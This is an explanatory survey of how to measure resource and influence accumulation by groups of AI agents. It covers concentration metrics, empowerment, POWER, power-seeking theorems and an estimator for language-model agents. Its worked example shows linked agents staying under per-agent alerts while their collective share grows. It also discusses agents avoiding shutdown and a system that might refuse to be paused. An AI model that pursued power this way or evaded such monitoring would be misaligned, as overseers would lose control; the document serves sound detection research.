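# Measuring resource and influence accumulation by groups of AI agents

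## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to accumulate resources or influence?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts, over many steps, toward a goal. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which a language model sits inside a scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary software that feeds the model information and turns its text into clicks, code, messages or payments. Such agents can hold things like a wallet balance, a server password, a rented computer or a social media account with followers. A group of agents accumulates resources or influence when its members' combined holdings grow over time. Each member's gain may be so small that someone who checks the agents one at a time finds nothing unusual, even as the total grows.

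### Agents, instances, operators and groups

Counting agents is harder than counting people because software is easy to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running copies. Each running copy is an instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the word a little more narrowly, for one context window (the text a model has in view) together with the user who started it, which is roughly one chat session. It treats instances as causally independent unless they interact or act on something they share, such as the same user's bank account. An instance can also start others. In the paper's example, a user asks for a personalised influence campaign, and the first instance creates many more, each aimed at one person. So two instances of the same model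 may be separate agents with different tasks and owners, and a single instruction may produce hundreds of agents.

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and can direct or stop it. The operator may be a company that runs AI systems for customers, or a user running a model on rented hardware. Chan and colleagues note that there are also chains, in which one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to someone else.

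A group consists of two or more agents whose actions are linked by common control, communication or shared resources. Four hundred trading bots under one owner therefore form a group even if they never communicate with each other. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) addresses the much harder question of when a set of agents should count as one unified agent, but adding up a group's holdings does not require an answer.

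A resource is anything that lets an agent do more later, including money, compute (processing time on computers), credentials and access rights. Influence is the ability to change what other agents or people believe or do. Each can be partly converted into the other, since followers can bring in money and money can buy advertising. Money and compute can be added up across a group's agents, but credentials and audiences may overlap. Two copies of a password give no more access than one, and two accounts with 10,000 followers each may reach far fewer than 20,000 people if they share followers. Measures borrowed from economics therefore fit money and compute best.

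### Stock and flow, capability and propensity

A stock is the amount held at one moment, and a flow is the amount that passes during a period. An agent that takes in $10,000 a day for its operator's customers and pays out $10,000 a day has a large flow but accumulates nothing, while an agent that keeps $1 a day has $365 after a year. The distinction matters because activity logs mostly record flows, such as transactions, requests and messages. To calculate a stock from them, an analyst needs the opening balance and both the inflows and outflows. Adding up only the incoming payments would count money the agent has already paid out.

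The amount of resources or influence a group is measured to hold is an outcome, which is different from its agents' capabilities and propensities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. For example, a model may be able to open a brokerage account but never do so unasked.

Psychologists have long measured such tendencies in people, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts their constructs to AI. The battery covers 28 propensities, each on a scale from −3 to +3. One is need for power, the tendency to seek personal impact or control, and another is power as a value, the tendency to treat status and control over people or resources as desirable ends. Romero and colleagues separate the two because research on humans does, but they leave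 open whether the distinction holds for artificial agents.

Outcomes also depend on an agent's environment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make this point about harm, which generally results from how a system's outputs interact with its environment and seldom from the outputs alone. The same applies to gains. An agent whose job is to sell things at a profit can become rich without any leaning toward control, while an agent with a strong leaning toward control ends up with nothing if it has no account to put money in.

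A rising balance is therefore weak evidence of power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep resources or influence beyond what the assigned task requires. Not all researchers define power-seeking relative to the task. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, defines it relative to short-term survival. It classifies an attack as power-seeking if the attacker is already secure, and as self-preservation if the attacker is trying to obtain the minimum it needs to stay alive. The same transfer of goods can count as either, depending on what the attacker already had and why it attacked.

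### Why measure it

Much of the interest in AI agents accumulating resources comes from the idea of instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some things, including resources, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's statement: that resources would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue those resources. Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that agents can pursue resources to different degrees. Most people want to be paid, few would take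 a great deal at serious expense to others, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. An argument that agents will seek some resources therefore does not show that they will try to rule the world.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is friendlier to the idea. He models a rational agent whose goals an observer knows nothing about, and concludes that power is useful for most goals it might have. But he proves that without substantive information about the goals, many of the agent's options cannot be ranked by power, so the result often predicts little. It predicts more for agents that have a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Neither philosopher's argument gives a forecast for a particular set of agents on a particular platform. Making one requires observing what the agents hold and how it changes.

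The other reason for measuring is that a group may behave in ways that none of its members do. Hammond and colleagues call a behaviour emergent when a system of interacting parts shows it and no part shows it alone. For example, a termite colony can build a mound even if a single termite can't, so "building a mound" predicts the colony's behaviour well but describes any single termite poorly. They suggest that power-seeking could likewise be useful to a collective even where it is of no use to the members. They call such discussions speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how human-level AI might lead to superintelligence, raises the similar possibility that a collective's intelligence grows with the number of agents and the density of their interactions, given enough compute. *Systemic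 Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that evaluators have to assess the system as a whole, because good behaviour by each component does not guarantee a good result for the system.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergence from what they call mere accumulation, where the whole is just the sum of its parts. They use "accumulation" to describe how parts relate to a whole, not growth over time. The boundary between the two categories is not sharp. In a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with its safeguards broken each generated vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. When the experimenters split the work between the two models, the rate rose to 43%. Hammond and colleagues cite this case as mere accumulation in one chapter, but in another they give the combining of individually safe models as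 the simplest example of a capability that no single agent has.

Both descriptions can seem right in the case of money. A group's balance is exactly the sum of its members' balances, but pooling the money may let the group buy something that no member could buy alone. For example, a hundred agents with $500 each can together put down a $50,000 deposit.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

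Someone who asks whether agents are accumulating resources might be asking how much one agent holds, how unequally holdings are spread among the agents, or what share a particular group holds compared with everyone else. Each of these can change while the others stay the same or move in the opposite direction.

For the spread, economists commonly use the Gini coefficient. If *n* agents hold amounts x₁ to xₙ and *m* is the average holding, then

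G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m)

The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference in holdings across all pairs of agents, divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 when all agents hold the same amount and 1 − 1/n when one of n agents holds everything, which is nearly 1 in a large population.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, measures concentration. If sᵢ is holder *i*'s share of the total, then

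HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the shares gives large holders far more weight than small ones. With *n* equal holders the index is 1/n, and with a single holder it is 1. Competition authorities usually express shares in percent, which makes the index's maximum 10,000. On that scale, the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, calls a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800.

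The index also jumps when two holders combine. ProMarket (2024), an online publication on competition policy, gives the example of a merger between firms with 15% and 10% of a market. Separately, the firms contribute 225 and 100 points to the HHI. The merged firm contributes 625, so the HHI rises by 300 even though neither firm has sold more.

The group's share needs no special formula. It is the members' combined holdings divided by the holdings of everyone in the comparison.

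### A worked example

Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 agents with $100 each, and its security team gets an alert whenever an agent gains more than $100 in a month. Four hundred of the agents form a linked group, and each of them gains $40 a month from outside the platform for ten months. The other 600 agents' balances don't change.

No alert goes off. Each member of the group now has $500, and the group as a whole has $200,000. The platform's total has grown from $100,000 to $260,000, so the group's share has risen from 40% to 77%, though the other 600 agents have lost no money.

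| Reading | Start | After ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Largest holding of any one agent | $100 | $500 |
| Group's share of all holdings | 40% | 77% |
| Gini inside the group | 0 | 0 |
| Gini over all 1,000 agents | 0 | 0.37 |
| HHI, every agent a separate holder | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
| HHI, the 400 as one holder | 0.16 | 0.59 |

When everyone holds one of two amounts, the Gini coefficient equals the richer set's share of the money minus its share of the population, which here is 0.77 − 0.40 = 0.37. That value would not look alarming for a country's incomes. Within the group, the coefficient stays at 0 because the members remain equal, so an analyst with data only on the group would see no inequality.

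The same balances give very different HHI readings depending on who counts as one holder. If every agent is a separate holder, the index is about 16 on the 10,000-point scale, which describes an extremely fragmented market. If the 400 agents count as one holder, it is about 5,900 and would have passed the 1,800 mark after the first month. Those thresholds come from merger control, where the holders are firms selling in one market, so here they only give a sense of scale. To decide who counts as one holder, an investigator needs evidence about who funds or controls the accounts.

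Small changes to the example show how much the three quantities can diverge. If the 400 had started with $20 each, two months at the same rate would have brought them level with the rest. The group's share would have risen from 12% to 40% while the Gini over all agents fell from 0.28 to 0, so someone looking only at the Gini would have seen a platform becoming more equal and missed the group's growth. If all 1,000 agents had belonged to the group and gained in the same proportion, neither the Gini nor the agent-by-agent HHI would have changed.

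A group's share depends just as much on whose holdings are counted in the total. If the total also included $1 million held by people on the same platform, the original group's share would have risen only from about 4% to 16%, although its members would have gained the same $160,000. A reported share therefore means little unless the report also states whose holdings the total includes.

### Kinds of evidence

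Five kinds of evidence bear on different aspects of whether a group of AI agents is accumulating resources or influence. One kind is formal measures, which start from a mathematical model of what an agent could bring about. For example, empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions determine future states, and POWER averages the value an agent could obtain across many possible goals. Most work on empowerment has dealt with single agents, but *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends it to several agents by treating their actions as signals that interfere on a shared channel.

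Tests give a model a task or scenario and score what it does, so they provide evidence about capability or propensity. Their weakness is that the results may not carry over to the real world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object that a questionnaire gives a model a short, tidy description and a few answers to choose from, whereas a deployed agent has to work out its situation from a stream of emails, files and chat messages and can act in many more ways.

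In a simulated economy, experimenters can see everything each agent holds and rerun the simulation with one thing changed, but the economy is invented. Payment records and access logs capture real activity. They show balances and movements but rarely motives, and they often omit names. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance an identifier and linking it to the instance that created it, which would make it easier to tell how many holders control a set of accounts.

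Investigations reconstruct a particular incident from whatever traces the agents left. They can establish who did what, and in what order, in more detail than any of the other methods, but only for groups that somebody has already noticed.

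## Can a group's power be defined precisely enough to compute?

Pooling lets a group's members do things that none of them could do alone, such as put down the $50,000 deposit, and adding up their balances doesn't measure this. Empowerment and POWER (in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word) are attempts to measure what agents can do. Both have exact definitions, and researchers can compute them in small model worlds. Extending them from one agent to a group requires an assumption about what the other agents do, and the results depend heavily on it.

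### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew adds to what they could do. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used information theory, the mathematics of communication, to turn this intuition into a quantity.

The starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, a draw among eight equally likely outcomes has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. If outcome *x* has probability p(x), then

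H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and the state S that follows it,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action. Suppose an agent sets a light switch up or down at random. The lamp is on or off with equal chance, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and a look at the switch removes all of it. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit. If the bulb is dead, it is 0.

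Mutual information depends on the agent's habits, though. An agent that always leaves the switch up scores 0, since the lamp was never in doubt, even though it could turn the lamp off at any moment. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information over all possible ways of choosing actions. Engineers use it to state how much information a noisy line can reliably carry. Empowerment treats the world as such a line, with actions going in and later states coming out:

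𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here p(a) is a probability distribution over the agent's actions. Salge and colleagues point out that the distribution that achieves the maximum need not resemble the agent's actual behavior. Empowerment therefore measures how much influence the agent could have rather than how much it exerts.

In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze on a grid, where an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Over five steps it has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of moves, but many end on the same square, and only the final square counts. In the open the agent can end on any of 61 squares, which gives about 5.9 bits. At the end of a long corridor it can reach only six, which gives about 2.6 bits. When the world includes chance, the analyst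 has to search for the best p(a), and a standard procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, does this.

The result also depends on how many steps ahead the analyst looks and on which parts of the world count as S. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* specifies those parts with a "sensor", which picks out what the agent seeks to control in the future state. Salge and colleagues say the same formula could cover money in a bank account or a chimpanzee's status in its group. To apply it to money, though, the analyst needs a model of which states a given bank balance makes reachable.

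### Two doors

Suppose a door opens only if two agents both turn their keys, and the only state of interest is whether the door is open. If either agent never turns its key, the other has 0 bits of empowerment, because nothing it does can open the door. But together the two agents can choose whether the door opens, so the pair has 1 bit.

If the second agent turns its key at random half the time, the first agent gets the highest mutual information by turning its own key 40% of the time. The door then opens 20% of the time, so the entropy of its state is 0.72 bits. When the first agent is known to have turned its key, one bit of uncertainty remains. This happens 40% of the time, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.40 bits. The first agent's empowerment is the difference, 0.32 bits.

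The opposite error occurs when either agent can open a door alone. If each agent's score assumes that the other doesn't use its key, each scores 1 bit. These scores add up to 2 bits, but the pair has only 1 bit because there is still just one door to open or leave shut.

| What the other agent does | Each agent, two-key door | Each agent, door that either can open | The pair, either door |
|---|---|---|---|
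| Never turns its key | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Turns it half the time, at random | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Always turns it | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Adding up individual scores can therefore understate or overstate what the group can do. The same door can produce either error, depending on what each score assumes about the other agent. If each score assumes that the other agent always turns its key, the two-key door also gives a sum of 2. The sum is right when the agents control separate things. For example, two agents that each control their own lamp have 1 bit each and 2 bits together.

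To score the group directly, an analyst can treat all its members' actions as one combined action. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) calls this joint empowerment:

𝔈ᴶ(s) = max over joint policies of I(S′; A₁, …, Aₙ | s)

where *s* is the present state and S′ the next one. The paper describes it as the empowerment of the collective seen as a single organism, and notes that it is an upper bound on each member's own empowerment. It also scales better than measuring every agent's influence on every other. For a group of 400 agents, that would mean 159,600 separate measurements.

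But the maximum is taken over joint policies, so it assumes the group coordinates perfectly. Two agents that have never exchanged a message get the same score as two that follow one operator's instructions. Joint empowerment is therefore best read as an upper limit, and how close a group can get to it depends on what links its members. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* instead treats the other agents' actions as interference and solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. This avoids an arbitrary guess about what the others will do, but it describes agents that each pursue their own empowerment, and a group under common control need not behave that way.

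The $50,000 deposit works like a door that needs a hundred keys. If each of the other 99 agents has a 50% chance of paying in, one agent's influence over the purchase is almost zero, while the group has a full bit of influence. Pooling information can have a similar effect. *Information Synergy Maximizes the Growth Rate of Heterogeneous Groups* (2023) defines synergy as the additional predictive power a group gains by pooling its members' information, compared with what each knows separately. In its model, agents that predict a shared environment better obtain more resources from it, so a group that combines the right signals grows faster than its members could alone. The paper demonstrates this with logic gates, and the two-key door is an AND gate.

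None of these scores assigns the pair's bit to either agent, but the Shapley value would split it equally between them. A member's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the group across all the orders in which the members could join.

### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from goals instead of information. It models the world as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, the actions available and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function R represents a goal by giving every state a number. A reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ as much as one received now, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. The optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect when starting in state *s*.

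An observer may not know what the agent wants, so the definition averages over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E over R from D of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

E stands for the average. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change because it is already there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the result to a single step. Without it, a reward of 1 at every future step would add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

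In a simple case, every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state receives that state's reward forever. That reward is ½ on average, so the agent's POWER is ½. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there can pick the better of the two. The expected maximum of two such random numbers is ⅔, so its POWER is ⅔. If an agent can choose among *k* states, all within one step, its POWER is k/(k + 1).

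In the same example, empowerment is log₂ k. Going from 1,000 options to 1,000,000 adds about 10 bits of empowerment but raises POWER only from 0.999 to 0.999999. POWER levels off because of the choice of D. Under a distribution in which a few states are extremely valuable and the rest are worth little, additional options could raise POWER much more.

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is a better measure than empowerment for this kind of model. In one of their small worlds, empowerment depends on whether it is measured an odd or even number of steps ahead, so it never settles on a long-run value. Two other worlds have equal empowerment at every horizon, even though in one of them the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. POWER is higher in that world for most goals. Turner and colleagues add that a version of empowerment based on whole paths, not only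 endpoints, might fix such cases.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues' best-known results concern which actions are optimal for most goals. Suppose state *s* offers everything that state *s′* offers, after some relabelling of states, and possibly more. For any distribution of reward functions, they consider every possible way of shuffling which states get which rewards. They prove that *s* has more POWER than *s′* under at least as many of these shufflings as *s′* has more than *s*. Under a further condition about which states can be reached in other ways, an action that leads to the larger set of options is also optimal under at least as many shufflings as one that leads to the smaller set.

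A third result covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For most shufflings, when such agents can choose between larger and smaller sets of long-run patterns, they end up in the larger ones. Shutdown is a single pattern with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it. The paper's example is Pac-Man without its usual scoring. If going left means being eaten at once, most reward functions favour going elsewhere, because the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures.

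"Most" here refers to a count of shufflings. It becomes a probability only if every shuffling is equally likely, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others. The results also assume perfect play in a finite world that the agent can fully observe.

Even within the theory, seeking POWER is not always optimal for an agent. The paper constructs a case in which going north leads to a state with POWER ¾ and going north-east leads to one with POWER ⅔. The northern state is better on average across reward functions, but it is a detour for most of them, so going north-east is optimal with probability ⅔. Measuring POWER therefore doesn't replace observing an agent's behavior.

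A second difficulty is that the definition assumes optimal play. An optimal player would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that every customer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing optimal play with the best policy the agent knows. An agent can then gain POWER by learning as well as by moving to a better position. This seems closer to what an investigator would want, since a group holding a thousand passwords has less reach if none of its members knows what they unlock.

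### POWER when other agents act

In a world with several agents, how well one can do depends on the others. Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, gives the example of work on a team. Colleagues who carry out all your wishes let you reach the best possible result, colleagues who sabotage you leave you with the worst, and most real teams are in between. His definition therefore takes the other players' strategies as an input:

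POWER(i, σ) = E over tᵢ of [max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

The type tᵢ stands for what player *i* wants, aᵢ is the player's action, and σ₋ᵢ is everyone else's strategy. The function fᵢ gives the player's expected reward from that action. The formula calculates the highest expected reward the player could get if the others kept to their strategies, averaged over what the player might want.

In the two-key door example, suppose an agent is equally likely to want the door open or shut and receives a reward of 1 if it gets the outcome it wants. Its POWER is ½ if the other agent never turns its key, ¾ if the other turns it half the time, and 1 if the other always turns it. POWER ranks these cases in the same order as empowerment, but an agent with no control still scores ½, because half the time it wants what happens anyway. A thousand such agents would have a combined score of 500. Summing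 POWER over a group is therefore even less meaningful than summing bits, unless the analyst first subtracts what each agent would get with no control.

Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same amount *c*, their POWERs add up to at least *c*. They add up to exactly *c* only when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, with each responding as well as possible to the rest. The total is at least *c* because each player's best response is worth at least as much as what the player actually does, and the players' actual expected rewards add up to *c*.

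Suppose two agents compete for $100 by each choosing heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both always choose heads, the first wins the $100, but the second could get it by switching to tails. Each therefore has a POWER of $100, for a total of $200. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than $50, so the total falls to $100. Total POWER falls as play improves, because agents that make fewer mistakes leave the others less to exploit.

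A falling total therefore doesn't show that agents hold fewer resources. The theorem also covers only constant-sum games, and the game between a platform's agents stops being constant-sum when a group brings in money from outside, as in the earlier example of 400 linked agents. At the opposite extreme, where all players have identical rewards, one player can gain without another losing. A follow-up to this project, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, hypothesizes a general relationship between how well agents' goals agree and how scarce POWER is, with these two extremes as limiting cases.

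Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI applied POWER to gridworlds (small simulated grids) with two agents. He found that agents whose final goals did not conflict still tended, on average, to compete over intermediate states. The effect was stronger when the agents could not occupy the same square, which is perhaps the simplest form of scarcity in a shared resource. Harris acknowledges that the human-and-AI version of the experiment models the limit case, not the transition to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews this line of work, credits his software, POWERplay, with making such incentives measurable and reproducible, and says that measurements so far have been at gridworld scale.

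### Power that others lose

When a group gains power, the most important effect can be on what other people are still able to do. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they lack a formal account of when seeking POWER disempowers others.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates a person's empowerment given a robot's policy. A change in the robot's behavior can therefore change the score even if the person's situation stays the same. The calculation also assumes the person can watch what happens and adjust, whereas the older version fixes all actions in advance. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, the score can't exceed 20 bits. To apply this to a group of agents, an analyst could compare a person's score when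 the group is idle with their score when it acts.

A person who can open a door alone has 1 bit of empowerment. If a group holds the door permanently shut or permanently open, the person has 0 bits, even if the person wanted the door that way. A loss of empowerment is therefore different from a loss of welfare, and an investigator would have to examine the two separately.

Other researchers build the measure from goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts with how well a person can attain each possible goal, combines those abilities into a score for the person, and then combines the scores across people and over future time. It is meant to give an AI system an objective that preserves human power, but the same calculations could also be used to record who lost which abilities. The individual scores matter because the total can rise while some people lose power.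 *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tests a similar approach and warns that a system built this way might shift power between people, manipulate their beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. The system would do these things only when they raised the total, and the paper leaves open whether they are undesirable.

An AI agent can reduce other people's power without seeking any for itself. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that helps one user while a bystander shares the space. The assistant's help reduced the bystander's empowerment, an effect they call bystander disempowerment, in 27% to 96% of their automatically generated gridworlds, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and capabilities. Because these worlds are artificial, the percentages are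 weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. But where every user has an assistant, every user is also a bystander to all the other assistants, and the losses could add up even if each assistant did exactly what its user asked.

### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

The theorems have drawn more criticism than the measures. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems don't support the prediction that AI agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. One reason is that a proof that most reward functions favour keeping options open doesn't show how much an agent would give up to do so. An agent that values being shut down could even count as seeking power, in the paper's sense, by shutting itself down.

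Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions as if nobody had chosen them. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most of these options are wrong, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to choose a wrong one. He makes the same point about an earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), which deals directly with resources. The agent in that model divides the universe into regions and strips resources from those it cares little about to improve the others. Thorstad replies that if its designers give a high weight to the region where people live, the same theorem implies that the agent will move resources toward people.

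Two more of Thorstad's complaints concern the kind of agent in the models. It is clever enough to overpower humanity, yet the mathematics represents it with simple reinforcement learning (training by reward), which psychologists consider inadequate even for human thought. It also has little or no moral understanding or motivation. In his later paper, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The refusal is some evidence that language models understand such instructions sensibly, but because the question was hypothetical, it is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

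His last complaint is that some of the threats have easy fixes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. But then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents prefer, and the argument about shutdown is weaker too. Defenders could instead accept that agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers have a simple way to make them harmless.

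Some replies narrow the gap. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the results to a broad class of decision-makers, including many that do not act optimally, as long as someone can redirect them toward different goals by changing a parameter. They speculate that trained agents may belong to this class, but Thorstad answers that this step needs its own argument. Tarsney drops the reinforcement-learning set-up and lets the agent rank final outcomes in any way, though he still assumes that it maximises expected utility. He still finds a default tendency toward power, with the limits on its predictive use described earlier. Turner and colleagues grant that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

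In a note on Stavrianos's post, Turner has since called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. Reward during training changes how a model behaves, but the resulting model need not have reward as its goal. So a theorem about the best policy for a reward function may reveal little about a model trained with that function.

These objections weaken forecasts that agents will seek power much more than they weaken the measures as descriptions of power. The two-key pair has 1 bit whether or not either agent wants the door open, and an analyst can compute the POWER of a position without predicting that any agent will move there.

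Dreamland causes trouble for the descriptions too, however. An agent that can only stay in one state has 0 bits of empowerment. If it can also move to any of a thousand interchangeable sheep-counting states, it has about 10 bits, and its POWER also rises if each state's reward is independent. Likewise, a group that can write any of a thousand meaningless lines into a log file would seem to have great control over the future. The analyst has to decide beforehand which differences between states count, for example by counting only balances, access rights and the options open to other people.

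## Can empowerment be estimated for agents built on language models?

Calculating empowerment exactly requires a list of states and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. An analyst has neither for a language-model agent working in a browser, where the state is the text on the page and the actions are also text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduced EELMA, a method that estimates a form of empowerment from logs of such agents. EELMA began as a research project, *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, whose stated motive was the lack of an empirical way to measure power in agents that might come to seek it.

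### Why counting fails on text

In a small world, an analyst can count how often each action in each state led to each later state, then calculate the mutual information from those frequencies.

This method fails on text because one state can have many descriptions. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a program that compares strings treats them as two states. If nearly every description in the log is unique, each one appears with only one action and one outcome. Knowing the action then doesn't help predict the outcome, so the estimate is close to 0 however much control the agent has. Song and colleagues showed this by having a small language model reword the states of a simple grid game. The true average was 0.134 bits, but counting on the reworded text gave 0.011.

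Finding the maximum over everything an agent could do is even harder. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each additional step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of available actions. With ten available actions, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, and an agent that can type any text has far more than ten actions.

### Control the agent exercises

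EELMA therefore drops the maximum. It estimates mutual information under the actions the agent actually takes, which Song and colleagues call effective empowerment:

𝔈(π) = average over states *s* of I(A; S* | s)

Here π is the agent's usual way of acting, A is its next action, and S* is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. With a discount rate of 0.9, for example, S* is nine steps ahead on average.

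Researchers now often call the original quantity potential empowerment. It is an upper limit on effective empowerment, which can be much lower. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same state and one leads to a different state. The agent can choose between two outcomes, so its potential empowerment is 1 bit. If it picks each action with equal probability, its effective empowerment is 0.08 bits.

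This matters for measuring accumulation because an agent that holds a hundred stolen passwords but uses none would get the same score as an agent without any.

### How the estimator works

EELMA first samples triples from the logs: what the agent observed, what it did, and what it observed some steps later in the same run. The estimator never receives the agent's goal or reward. A pretrained text encoder then turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network compresses the embedding to 32 numbers. Two descriptions of the same state should have similar embeddings, which lets EELMA avoid the problem with counting.

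Next, EELMA uses contrastive training to learn two scores. It trains the observation score to identify the true later observation in a batch of 256, given the present observation. The others in the batch come from different runs. It trains the action score on the same task, but with the agent's action as an additional input. After training, each score approximates the logarithm of how many times more likely a later observation is given the score's inputs than in the logs as a whole.

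The last step is to subtract the observation score from the action score:

log [P(o*|o, a) / P(o*)] − log [P(o*|o) / P(o*)] = log [P(o*|o, a) / P(o*|o)]

where *o* is the present observation, *a* the action and o* the later observation. The overall frequency P(o*) cancels, which leaves the extra information that the action gives about the future. The average over the log is the estimate. The action score alone would not be enough because, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, empowerment requires outcomes conditioned on the current state. Without the subtraction, an agent would get credit for the fact that one page of an online shop usually leads to another page of the same shop.

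Suppose an agent on a login page enters the right password half the time. The right password leads to a dashboard, a wrong one leads to an error message, and dashboards make up 1% of all later pages in the logs. Given only the login page, a dashboard is 50 times as likely as its 1% base rate, and given the right password as well, it is 100 times as likely. The base-2 logarithms of these two ratios differ by exactly 1 bit, whatever share of the logs dashboards make up.

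In practice the scores contain leftover terms that depend on the observation and the action. These terms vanish only with perfect training and an unlimited number of wrong candidates to choose among. With 256 per batch they can remain, and they push the estimate up or down if they don't cancel on average. EELMA's estimates are sometimes negative, although true mutual information never is. Song and colleagues attribute this to limited samples and approximation error. Each matching exercise gives a lower bound on a true quantity, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound in either direction, so the true value may be lower than EELMA's estimate.

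### Tests where the answer is known

Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two text games small enough to compute the true effective empowerment. In Gridworld, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5-by-5 grid containing boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks among three rods, which have 81 possible arrangements. Across states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures agreement about order, so EELMA was good at telling high-control states from low-control ones in these games. For example, an agent shut in by fixed boxes scored low, and one that could push the boxes away scored higher.

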